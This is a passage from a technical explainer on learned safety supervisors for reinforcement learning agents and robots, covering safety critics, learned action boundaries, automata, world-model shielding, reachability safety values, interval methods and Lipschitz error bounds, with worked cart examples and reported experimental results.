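Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ · E[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

Here c_t is 1 if the state at step t is a violation and 0 if not. E is the average over the possible next states and actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later violations count for less. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that a violation ever occurs.

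Suppose the cart coasts at 5 m and 4 m/s, then brakes at 3 m. Half a second later it is 1.25 m from the wall, still braking, and after another half second it hits the wall. With γ = 0.8, the scores, working backwards from the crash, are:

- contact with the wall: 1
- braking at 1.25 m: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- braking at 3 m: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- coasting at 5 m: 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512

The supervisor refuses an action if its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it refuses coasting at 5 m, although nobody labelled that action as the cause. Thananjeyan and colleagues used this threshold with γ = 0.8 in one of their tasks. In practice the critic is a neural network, and training adjusts it until the two sides of the equation are roughly equal on the recorded steps.

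Discounting can give a low score to a crash that is certain but distant. At 12 m/s the cart needs 36 m to stop. If it coasts when it is 41 m from the wall, it is 35 m away at the next decision and hits the wall five seconds later, even with full braking. The score for coasting is 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09, so the supervisor accepts it. A larger γ would raise the score, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised γ too far, high scores spread over so many states that the critic could hardly separate safe states from unsafe ones.

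The score also depends on what the agent does next. If the agent in the records always coasts again at 5 m, coasting at 7 m scores 0.8 × 0.512 = 0.41, and the supervisor refuses it even though the backup could still have stopped the cart. If the agent always brakes at 5 m, the same action scores 0. Recovery RL reduces this problem by training the critic on the combined behaviour of the agent and a learned backup, called the recovery policy. But the recovery policy learns to lower the critic's score, so an error in the critic can cause errors in that policy too.

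To get enough violations, the researchers caused them deliberately, for example by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. Between 2 and 17% of the recorded steps contained a violation. In simulation, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles, it achieved 3 times as many, based on three runs of each method.

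They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. It was in control in 95 to 98% of violations when the task was to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. When a second arm moved through the workspace, the share fell to 55% with one type of recovery policy and 27% with the other. On the real robot it was 0%, so the critic had missed the danger in every case. The high figures may also include misses by the critic, because an alarm that came too late to prevent the violation counted as a failure of the recovery policy.

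One response is to train the critic to estimate safety conservatively, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) do in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. They also derive an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every stage of training. Failures can still happen under this bound, and a conservative critic refuses more actions that would have been safe.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) addresses the dependence on the agent's current behaviour. It estimates how likely failure is in each state from everything the agent has experienced under its earlier policies. A version that used only data from the current policy also improved on the underlying learning algorithm, but did no better than the version with the full history. The paper attributes this to older data covering more of the state space and making the estimates change less when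 the policy changes. These estimates help an agent learn and do not block actions, but the argument for keeping old data applies to supervisors too. One risk is that old data reflects behaviour the agent has since abandoned. If earlier policies often coasted again at 5 m, coasting at 7 m will still look dangerous after the agent has learned to brake.

### Learning a boundary between actions

If actions are continuous quantities, such as acceleration or steering angle, the supervisor can learn where the permitted actions end in each state. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, train a neural network that takes the state x and outputs a vector a(x) and a number b(x). The supervisor accepts an action u if

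a(x) · u ≥ b(x).

If the proposed action is not permitted, the supervisor executes the closest permitted action. The boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, called a discriminating hyperplane, is a single number if there is one control and a straight line if there are two. A flat boundary suits the many mechanical systems in which doubling an action doubles its effect on how the state changes.

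Let u be the cart's acceleration over the next half second. If the cart starts 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, it will end the half second 3 − u/8 metres from the wall, moving at 4 + u/2 m/s. It can still stop if (4 + u/2)²/4 is at most 3 − u/8, so u must be at most −0.94. The supervisor therefore accepts braking at 0.94 m/s² or harder. At 7 m and the same speed, the limit is +0.85, so the cart may speed up a little.

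Lavanakul and colleagues tested two ways of learning the boundary. One, supervised training, starts from a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. They sampled states from this set, tried several hundred actions in each, and labelled an action unsafe if the system left the set shortly afterwards. In training, they weighted a missed unsafe action five or ten times as heavily as a needless refusal. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the resulting supervisor prevented all violations in three different tasks without retraining. However, somebody had to supply the safe set, which is most of the work for a new system.

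The other way to train the supervisor is by trial and error, with a reward for staying within the limits and a penalty for each violation. On the cart with the pole, this supervisor allowed far fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that learns the task and the safety limits together. On a simulated running robot with 16 state variables and six controls, it did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian. The researchers noticed that the states the robot reached while learning its task differed from the ones they had trained the supervisor on.

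### Learning a small automaton from traces

Whether an action is safe often depends on only a few features of the situation. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) discard the other features and learn a small automaton, a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. They recorded agents crossing grids with pits and slippery tiles, and from each run kept only the actions, the type of terrain, and which neighbouring tiles were pits.

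The learning algorithm arranges the runs in a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges any two points in the tree if what follows them does not differ statistically, and converts the counts into probabilities. If 8 of 100 recorded moves from a slippery tile ended in a pit, the automaton gives that move an 8% risk. For each action, the supervisor calculates the best achievable chance of avoiding pits over the next two steps. It refuses the action if this chance is less than 95% of that of the safest action available. If the safest action has a 90% chance, the cut-off is 85.5%. If it has only a 50% chance, the cut-off is 47.5%, so the supervisor can allow a high-risk action when the alternatives are also risky.

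Tappler and colleagues tested supervision on 24 grids of three types, relearning the automaton after every 1,000 episodes and repeating each experiment 30 times. Supervision made no difference on the three smallest grids where the route zigzagged between pits. On the next larger grids of this type, supervised agents began reaching the goal in about half as many episodes as unsupervised ones. On the two largest, unsupervised agents still could not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. However, the number of violations on the very largest grid varied widely between supervised runs until the end. Supervision also helped on large grids with walls, where the benefit was greatest when the automaton had far fewer states than the grid had tiles. It had hardly any effect on grids with slippery shortcuts, where agents found safe paths without help.

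An earlier method, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), expresses the safety requirement as an automaton in which a run that leaves the safe states can never return. It also learns from experience during operation, but Tappler and colleagues point out that it assumes a deterministic environment. That assumption fails on a slippery tile, for example, where the same move can have different results.

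### Kinds of violation that nobody has recorded

All these supervisors learn about danger from examples, so they accept a new kind of violation unless they happen to generalise to it. Suppose the log covers the cart at 2 and 4 m/s. Coasting is safe down to 2 m from the wall at the lower speed and 6 m at the higher one. A classifier that draws a straight line through these two limits will put the limit for 8 m/s at 14 m. The true limit is 20 m, because the cart covers 4 m before its next decision and then needs 16 m to stop. The supervisor therefore accepts coasting at 15 m, and the cart crashes. If the classifier had also received the square of the speed as an input, it could have learned the correct limit from the same records. The log can't show which version is correct, because both fit it perfectly.

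A designer can instead choose how the supervisor treats actions that are missing from the records. Tappler and colleagues propose treating them as harmless while the agent is learning, because it would otherwise never explore, and as violations once the supervisor is permanently deployed. The stricter rule prevents misses but also makes the supervisor refuse every safe action that nobody has tried. It also fails in a state where nobody has tried any action. Every action there has a safety score of zero, so none scores below 95% of the best and the supervisor accepts them all. Such a state needs a separate rule, such as handing control to the backup policy, which only helps if that policy works there.

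Saunders and colleagues suggest searching for catastrophes, for example by training an agent to cause them in simulation. This would enlarge the records, but only with accidents that the simulator can produce. They also suggest learning a world model by exploring safe situations and using it to predict catastrophes that have never occurred, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

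## Predicting violations with a learned world model

The classifiers and critics described so far learn directly which actions are dangerous. A supervisor can instead learn a world model that predicts the result of each action, and check the predicted result for violations. This lets it refuse an action that appears in no record, such as coasting towards a wall at a speed the cart has never driven, as long as the model predicts the motion correctly at that speed.

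### Training the world model

A world model learns from recorded sequences of observations and actions. Many of the supervisors below use a model from Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents that practise inside a learned model of their environment. Its latent state consists of a memory h and a description z of the present situation. At each step t of a recording, the model does the following:

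1. It computes a new memory from the previous latent state and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. The transition predictor estimates the present description from the memory alone. Call this estimate ẑ_t.
3. The encoder computes the description z_t from the memory and the new observation, such as a camera image.
4. A decoder reconstructs the observation from h_t and z_t.

A single image shows how far the cart is from the wall but not how fast it is moving, so the memory has to carry information about speed over from earlier images. Training reduces the reconstruction error and the gap between ẑ_t and z_t. Once the gap is small, the model can predict many steps ahead without a camera by repeating the first two steps with ẑ in place of z.

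The recording supplies the correct answers for all of these predictions, so nobody has to label them. But learning to predict an image of a cart touching a wall doesn't teach the model that touching the wall is forbidden. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, therefore add a violation predictor, a small network that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. They train it together with the rest of the model, using a yes-or-no label for every recorded state.

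These labels are much easier to obtain than labels for actions. A bump sensor can mark when the cart touches the wall. Nobody has to identify coasting at 5 m as the cause, because the transition predictor connects that action with the contact three decisions later. The recordings must still contain violations. He et al. acknowledge that their agent must enter unsafe states during training unless earlier data is available.

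### Sampling possible futures

He et al. call their method latent shielding. At every decision, the supervisor simulates the proposed action in the world model and lets the agent's policy, with a little random noise, choose the actions after that. It stops after H steps and counts the trace as unsafe if the violation predictor flags any state in it. It repeats this N times and refuses the action if the share of unsafe traces exceeds a threshold. With 20 traces and a threshold of 15%, four unsafe traces are enough for a refusal. After a refusal, the supervisor tests other actions the same way until one passes. If none does, it picks one at random.

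Bastani's check simulates the backup policy after the proposed action, whereas this one simulates the agent. Simulating the agent can cause needless refusals. If the agent would coast all the way to the wall, a supervisor with a six-step look-ahead refuses coasting at 11 m and 4 m/s, although the cart could still brake in time from as close as 5 m. It can also cause misses. If the agent would swerve around the wall from 3 m, the traces look safe, but a backup that can only brake could not prevent a crash from that distance.

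The look-ahead must also be long enough. With H = 2, coasting at 5 m passes the check because the cart doesn't touch the wall until the third step. A longer look-ahead takes more computing time and lets the model's errors accumulate over more steps.

Early in training, the untrained violation predictor may happen to flag every state. The supervisor then blocks the agent from exploring, and the model never gets the data it needs to improve. To avoid this, He and colleagues start with the supervisor off. In one environment they switched it on for every third episode after 10 episodes, for every other episode after 20, and permanently after 30. Agents trained this way earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents supervised from the start, but the supervisor cannot prevent violations while it is off.

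The test environment was a grid world that the agent sees only as images. With a fixed layout, trained agents caused 0.30 violations per 500-step episode with supervision and 2.25 without it. When the layout changed between episodes, they caused 4.5 with supervision and 33.7 without it. A supervisor that ran the environment's actual program instead of a learned model allowed no violations in either version, so the remaining violations come from the learned model and the sampling together. Supervision helped much less during training on changing layouts, where it reduced total violations only from 15,309 to 14,018.

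Unlike a classifier, a learned world model lets an operator replay the simulated traces that led to a refusal and see what the supervisor predicted.

### Adding a backup policy and a longer look-ahead

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the random last resort with a backup policy trained inside the world model to avoid violations. The model also predicts a cost for each state, which should be 0 for a safe state and a fixed number C for a violation. The cost of a trace is the sum of γ^{t−1}c_t over its steps, where c_t is the predicted cost at step t and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A trace counts as safe if its cost is below γ^{T−1}C. If the predictions are right, a violation at or before step T adds at least that much, so a trace containing one does not count as safe.

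They simulate only 15 steps, because errors build up in longer traces. A safety critic, like those in the previous section, then estimates the cost of everything after the last simulated step. This extends the look-ahead T to 30 steps.

The supervisor accepts the action if the share of safe traces is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Δ is the risk of a violation within the look-ahead that the operator is willing to take, and ε is an allowance for error in the estimate. In the experiments, Δ was 0.1 and ε was 0.09, so at least 99% of the traces had to be safe. The supervisor sampled 512 traces, so it accepted an action only if at most five of them were unsafe.

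### Sampling error and model error

A share estimated from a limited number of traces varies by chance. The first theorem in Goodall and Belardinelli states how many traces are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated share is within ε of the true probability of a safe trace if the number of traces m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent yes-or-no results is likely to be from its expected value. For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, m must be at least 200 × ln 200, or about 1,060.

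If the operator tolerates a risk of 10%, the supervisor accepts an action only when at least 1,007 of the 1,060 traces (95%) are safe. It will then nearly always refuse an action with a true risk of 7%, although that is within the limit. An earlier paper, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), considers subtracting ε from 90% instead of adding it, but chooses the stricter rule. Subtracting ε would lower the cut-off to 85%, which would avoid such refusals but could let through an action with a risk of up to 20%.

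The theorem assumes that the traces come from the true dynamics, so it bounds only the sampling error. In the earlier wet-floor example, a model trained only on dry floors would predict that all 1,060 simulated carts stop in time, and a million more traces would give the same estimated risk of zero.

A second theorem covers traces from a learned model. It reserves half of ε for the model's errors and half for sampling. Because m grows with 1/ε², the supervisor now needs four times as many traces, or about 4,239. The theorem also assumes that the model is nearly right in every state. If the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most d, then its probability for any event over an n-step trace is off by at most nd. The 2023 theorem allows d to be at most ε/n. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*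 (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a different measure of distance, and its condition works out at half that, ε/(2n), which is less than 0.001 for an error of 0.05 over 30 steps. A model that predicts the brakes always respond breaks this condition if, in some state, the real brakes fail to respond once in 100 steps.

The settings of the Atari experiments fall short of this in two ways. With 512 traces and ε = 0.09, the first theorem gives a confidence of 99.95%, but the second gives only 75%, even for a model that meets its condition. The condition is also very hard to meet. Goodall and Belardinelli derive how often an agent must try each action in a state to learn its outcome probabilities closely enough. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next positions, their formula requires about 14 million tries per action for d = 0.003, the value needed for ε = 0.09 and 30 steps.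 The bound is conservative, and they point out that the model may need this accuracy only in states that matter for safety, but nobody checked whether the models reached it in the games.

The theorems also apply only to accepted actions. After the supervisor refuses an action, safety depends on the backup policy. The supervisor does not check whether that policy can still prevent a violation, although Bastani's proof relied on this check.

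### Atari games and the conflict between agent and supervisor

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each, using safety labels that earlier researchers had written for the games. They counted every violation during training:

| Game | Violations without supervision | Violations with supervision | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
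| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |

The supervised agents also reached similar or higher best scores, up to 30 times higher in Seaquest. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the fact that avoiding violations helps the player win in some games. They ran each agent only once per game, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. In Enduro, a racing game where the violation is crashing the car, two older algorithms with no safety mechanism crashed less often than the supervised agent.

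In other tasks, safety and reward conflict. In Safety Gym, a benchmark where simulated vehicles drive to a goal past hazards, Goodall and Belardinelli found that the supervised agents' results varied widely from run to run. They attribute this to the shortest route leading through a hazard. The agent heads into it, the supervisor brakes, and the agent proposes the same move again because its reward doesn't encourage another route. The backup policy doesn't drive around the hazard either, because its only objective is to avoid violations.

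Their solution is to penalise the agent during training for violations the model predicts. In three Safety Gym tasks, with five runs each, the supervised and penalised agents caused 41 to 63% fewer violations than a Dreamer agent with an adjustable penalty but no supervisor. They also scored lower, averaging 9 to 11 in the hardest task, compared with 16 for the Dreamer agent after the same amount of training. Over a longer run of 10 million frames, training became unstable with the simplest penalty but stayed steady with two more elaborate ones.

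A supervisor can therefore be safe with any agent but useful only with some. Bastani's cart that barely moved had the same problem. A better backup was enough to solve it there, but here the agent also has to learn from the refusals.

### Learning a safety value

Sampling futures requires a copy of the agent's policy, so it can't be used to supervise a person. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces the latent safety filter, a supervisor that doesn't need the policy because it learns, for every latent state, whether any sequence of actions could still prevent a violation.

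Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in violations. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will meet from state s onwards if it always takes the best available action. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Suppose a robot reaches past a block that can be upright, tipping or fallen, with margins of 2, 1 and −1. Only a fallen block is a violation. While the block is upright, a gentle movement leaves it upright and a rough one starts it tipping. Once it is tipping, it falls whatever the robot does and then stays down.

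- **Fallen:** V = −1, because nothing changes any more.
- **Tipping:** V = min{1, −1} = −1. No violation has occurred, but every action leads to one.
- **Upright:** V = min{2, max{V, −1}}, because the best action leads back to the same state.

The last equation holds for V = 2, which is the right answer, but also for every other number from −1 to 2. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a version with a discount γ below 1, which has only one solution:

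V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

With γ = 0.9, the values are −1 for fallen, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 for tipping, and 2 for upright. The supervisor predicts the next state, accepts the action if that state's value is above a threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. With a threshold of 0, it accepts the gentle movement and rejects the rough one.

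The discount has the same drawback as in a safety critic. Suppose the block falls slowly, through a series of tipping states that all have a margin of 1. Counting back from the fall, their values are −0.8, −0.62, −0.46, −0.31, −0.18, −0.06 and 0.04. Seven steps before the fall, the value is positive although nothing can save the block, so a supervisor with a threshold of 0 would miss the action that led there. With γ = 0.99, the value stays negative for the last 68 steps before the fall. A higher threshold also helps. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.4 in their manipulation experiments, and they note that practitioners often choose positive thresholds to allow for numerical errors and delays.

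For a robot with cameras, nobody can write down ℓ or f. The researchers train a classifier on images labelled as failure or no failure and use its output as ℓ. The transition predictor replaces f. In one of their experiments the latent state has 544 numbers, far too many to calculate V exactly, so they approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which causes no further violations in the real world. Each simulated run starts from a real recorded observation, and in their first experiment they stopped each run after 25 steps, before it could drift too far from the training data.

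If the model predicts several possible outcomes, the method averages their values, and the average can hide a rare danger. Suppose a movement leaves the block upright nine times out of ten and tips it once. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 1.72, far above the threshold. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several sampled outcomes instead, which would lead to more refusals.

### Testing the safety value on images and on a real robot

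The first test was a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to compute the correct safety value for comparison. Working from images and the car's heading, the supervisor wrongly rated about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe. A version that knew the car's exact position and dynamics had rates of about 5% and 1%. From 250 starting states in which perfect steering would have avoided the obstacle, the learned backup avoided it in 240, compared with 246 for the version with exact knowledge.

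This model was trained on 2,000 runs of random driving that covered all the car's actions. When the researchers left right turns out of the data, the supervisor rated a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could prevent a collision. This led to needless refusals. If the data instead lacks violations, the model cannot predict them, so the supervisor misses them.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one failed run, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The failure classifier responded only at step 28, when they had fallen.

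The researchers also trained a safety critic with the same equation as Recovery RL, using the same world model and classifier. Each method supervised the same agent for 50 runs:

| Supervisor | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
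| Safety value | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter critic was almost as safe as the safety value but hardly ever let the robot finish. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold. Even the best supervisor failed in one run out of five, which is far too often for anything that could hurt someone.

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, with spilling as the violation. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills, and they labelled the failures by hand. They then supervised a policy that had learned to grasp the bag at the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without supervision and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the supervisor, so the refusals did not hinder it. With a human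 operator, the same supervisor stopped the person from jerking the bag up by its closed end but allowed slower movements from side to side.

The supervisor still prevented spills when the bag had a different colour or lay on a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags, although with one of them it started to intervene before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar but the transition predictor had not been trained on how stiffer bags move, so the model predicted the wrong future. They offer no formal guarantee, because errors in the model, the classifier and the learned value can add up.

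The operator also has to train a new safety value for every new constraint. The paper proposes making the constraint an input to the value, so that one trained supervisor could handle many constraints. AnySafe, a later latent safety filter, lets the operator set the constraint at run time.

### Replacing estimated probabilities with intervals

All these supervisors rely on a single best estimate of what will happen, however little data supports it. In environments with a finite number of states, we can calculate how wrong the estimate might be. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) count how often each action leads from one state to another, calculate an interval for each probability from these counts, and assume the worst case within the intervals.

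Suppose the cart coasts 100 times from the same state and never ends up in an unrecoverable one. The best estimate of the risk is zero, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. After 1,000 such tries, it still runs to 0.4%. The intervals for all transitions must hold at once, so each one has to be wider in a larger environment. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, 100 tries can rule out only risks above about 10%.

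The supervisor has a budget for the probability of a violation over the whole run. For each state, it calculates the lowest risk the agent can achieve under the worst probabilities in the intervals. It permits a choice only if the choice's worst-case risk fits the remaining budget. With a budget of 5% and a worst-case risk of 3.6%, the agent may coast once. This leaves about 1.4%, too little to coast again from a state with the same risk. The supervisor may still let the agent coast with a probability of up to about 40% if the alternative has no risk. A supervisor that used the best estimate, which is zero, would let the cart coast indefinitely.

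Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the supervisor permits stays within the budget, as long as the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The supervisor is also no stricter than necessary given those intervals. This guarantee is stronger than the second theorem for sampled futures because the data determines how large the model's error can be. No amount of data can prove that an unobserved outcome is impossible, so the guarantee still assumes that someone knows which outcomes are possible or has set a minimum probability for any outcome that can happen.

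The researchers tested the method on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to permit any policy. At all larger sample sizes, the supervised agents met the safety requirement, and their rewards approached those of agents whose supervisor used the true probabilities. Agents whose supervisor used best estimates of the probabilities often earned high rewards but frequently violated the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to detect small excesses over the permitted risk.

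This method treats every state separately, so it does not assume that similar states behave similarly. However, it requires sampling every action in every state, which the researchers did in a simulator. A real cart's position and speed are continuous, so the operator must either divide the track into cells and treat each cell as one state, or assume, as Gaussian-process shielding does, that the world changes smoothly enough for a measurement in one state to apply to nearby states.

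## Turning a continuity assumption into a safety margin

Almost every state that a real cart reaches is new, and past records alone do not limit what can happen there. Suppose an operator tests the brakes at 3.9 and 4.1 m/s, and both times the cart slows by 2 m/s every second. Brakes that fail at exactly 4 m/s would have produced the same two measurements. Another test at 3.99 m/s would not rule out such a failure, because there are always untested speeds in between.

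*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) concludes that this kind of safe learning is impossible in general without further assumptions. If a system's dynamics can be discontinuous, even a slight change in the policy can lead to drastically different behaviour.

The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity. A function h is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for any two inputs z₁ and z₂,

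‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

The double bars stand for length, so ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The output never changes by more than L times that distance. L is called a Lipschitz constant. Any larger number also meets the condition, but the smallest one that does gives the tightest bounds.

The cart's stopping distance is v²/4 metres. Between 0 and 8 m/s it rises by at most 4 m for each extra m/s, so L = 4. If the measured stopping distance at 4 m/s is 4 m, the cart needs at most 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 m at 5 m/s. The true figure is 6.25 m. If the cart never exceeds 5 m/s, L drops to 2.5 and the bound to 6.5 m, so it is better to use a constant that covers only the speeds the cart can reach. If the brakes failed at exactly 4 m/s, the stopping distance would jump and no finite L would exist. The continuity assumption rules this case out, so a supervisor that relies on it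 can be unsafe if the assumption is false.

### Bounding the error of a learned model

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply the assumption to the error of a learned model. Let f be the true dynamics and g the model. The error f − g is known wherever there is a training point (x̄, ū), because the record contains the true next state. For a new pair (x, u), subtract the error at the training point and add it back:

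(f − g)(x, u) = [(f − g)(x, u) − (f − g)(x̄, ū)] + (f − g)(x̄, ū)

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. If L is a Lipschitz constant of f − g, the part in square brackets is at most L times the distance between the two pairs. Therefore

‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ L · ‖(x, u) − (x̄, ū)‖ + ‖f(x̄, ū) − g(x̄, ū)‖.

The model's error at a new point is at most L times the distance to a training point, plus the error at that training point. To get a single bound ε for a whole region, take b, the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and e, the largest training error:

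ε = L · b + e

Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a system with one state variable, where L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161. The bound is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186. Collecting enough data to halve b would only lower the bound to 0.151, because most of it is training error, so a better model would help more here than denser data.

The bound is much tighter because the constant applies to the model's error rather than to the dynamics. A cart that starts a metre further from the wall also ends its next step a metre further away, so the constant of its dynamics is at least 1. If a model has learned this, its error hardly depends on position. Without a model, a supervisor would have to reuse the outcome of the nearest recorded action, which could be off by 0.36 or more at a distance of 0.3633.

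### The trusted domain

The bound holds only in the region where L is valid. Knuth and colleagues call this region the trusted domain and build it from balls of radius r around the training points, leaving out points where the model fits badly. Since the real system may end up as far as ε from the predicted state, their planner stays at least ε inside the edge. If L is below 1 and r is larger than e/(1 − L), a pair meets this requirement when some training point lies within r − ε of it, which is easy to check. With the figures above and r = 0.4, the training point must be within 0.214.

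The trusted domain is used for planning, but a supervisor can also check whether each proposed action falls inside it. The supervisor can refuse any action that falls outside, even if the model predicts no danger, because no record supports the model's prediction there.

The researchers correct the course at every step to stop errors from adding up. The controller measures the system's actual state and picks an action that, according to the model, leads to the next planned state. The system then lands within ε of that state, and the next correction starts from there. Their proof requires a deterministic system, a model in which the controls have a linear effect, and at least as many controls as state variables. The cart fails the last condition because it has a position and a speed but only one control. The guarantee also depends on three Lipschitz constants that the researchers estimate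 from samples. Each estimate has a 97.5% chance of being high enough, so the chance that all three are high enough is about 93%.

All the experiments were in simulation. The first robot was a quadrotor with six state variables and six controls, and its model was trained on 9 million points near hovering flight. The bound was 0.134, and over 100 flights between random points the largest deviation from the plan was about 0.01. A planner that used the same kind of model but ignored the trusted domain had an average worst deviation of 10.6. Without course corrections that figure was 4.3, because the corrections relied on a model that was badly wrong outside the domain. In a test with obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 plans without a collision.

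The second robot was a seven-jointed arm that had to move from below a table to above it. Its training data were 15,266 points recorded along and around an expert's movements. None of 20 plans led to a collision, while a plan made without the trusted domain drove the arm into the table. The bound was 0.111 and the largest deviation was 0.107, so cutting the margin by 5% would have made it too small. For the quadrotor, a tenth of the margin would have been enough. A designer cannot tell beforehand from the calculation which of these cases applies.

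### How the error grows over several steps

In a simpler test by Knuth and colleagues with two state quantities, the worst deviation averaged 0.1 with the corrections and 12.8 without them. A supervisor that simulates the backup policy, as in Bastani's check, has to work without the corrections. It must decide whether the cart will stop in time before the measurements needed to correct the later steps exist.

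Let F(x) be the real state one step after x when the backup policy acts, and G(x) the state the model predicts. Suppose F has the Lipschitz constant λ, and F and G never differ by more than ε. If the predicted state x̂ₖ is at most rₖ away from the real state xₖ, then after one more step

‖F(xₖ) − G(x̂ₖ)‖ ≤ ‖F(xₖ) − F(x̂ₖ)‖ + ‖F(x̂ₖ) − G(x̂ₖ)‖ ≤ λrₖ + ε.

The old error grows or shrinks by the factor λ, and the model adds a new error of up to ε. Starting from a known state, the error radius after n steps is

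rₙ = ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹),

which equals nε if λ = 1 and ε(λⁿ − 1)/(λ − 1) otherwise. With a one-step error of 0.05, this gives:

| State Lipschitz constant λ | Error radius after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.30 | 9.33 |

With λ = 0.9, the radius never exceeds 0.5, however long the simulation runs. This is typical of a backup policy that steers towards one state, so that two runs starting apart come together. With λ = 1.2, the runs move apart, as they do when a pole is tipping over, and the bound is useless after 20 steps.

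Suppose the supervisor simulates the cart's braking in ten steps of 0.2 s and predicts that it will stop 0.5 m from the wall. With λ = 0.9, the cart really stops at least 0.17 m short, and the supervisor can accept the action. With λ = 1.0, the cart might just touch the wall, and with λ = 1.2 the bound extends 0.8 m past it, so in both cases the supervisor has to refuse. The general rule is to accept an action only if

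- every predicted state lies in the trusted domain and is further from any violation than the error radius at that step, and
- the backup policy can hold the system safely from every state within the error radius of the last predicted one.

The second condition matters because a cart that the model predicts to be standing still may in fact still be rolling.

For the braking cart, λ is about 1.1 if one metre counts the same as one metre per second, because a cart that is 1 m/s faster covers 0.2 m more in each step. The radius after ten steps is then 0.82 m, and the supervisor refuses. The actual error may well be far smaller, since the formula assumes that every step's error is as large as possible and in the worst direction. Lowering ε shrinks the radius in proportion. Stronger brakes also shrink it by shortening the run. Measuring the cart's position more often does not help, because the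 supervisor must still predict the whole braking run at each decision.

### Models with a built-in measure of uncertainty

A Lipschitz bound is the same for likely errors and very unlikely ones. A Gaussian process instead gives each prediction a probability distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation. A formula called the kernel sets how closely two outputs are related, based on the distance between their inputs. The standard deviation is small near a measurement, and far from all measurements it returns to the value the designer assumed before seeing any data.

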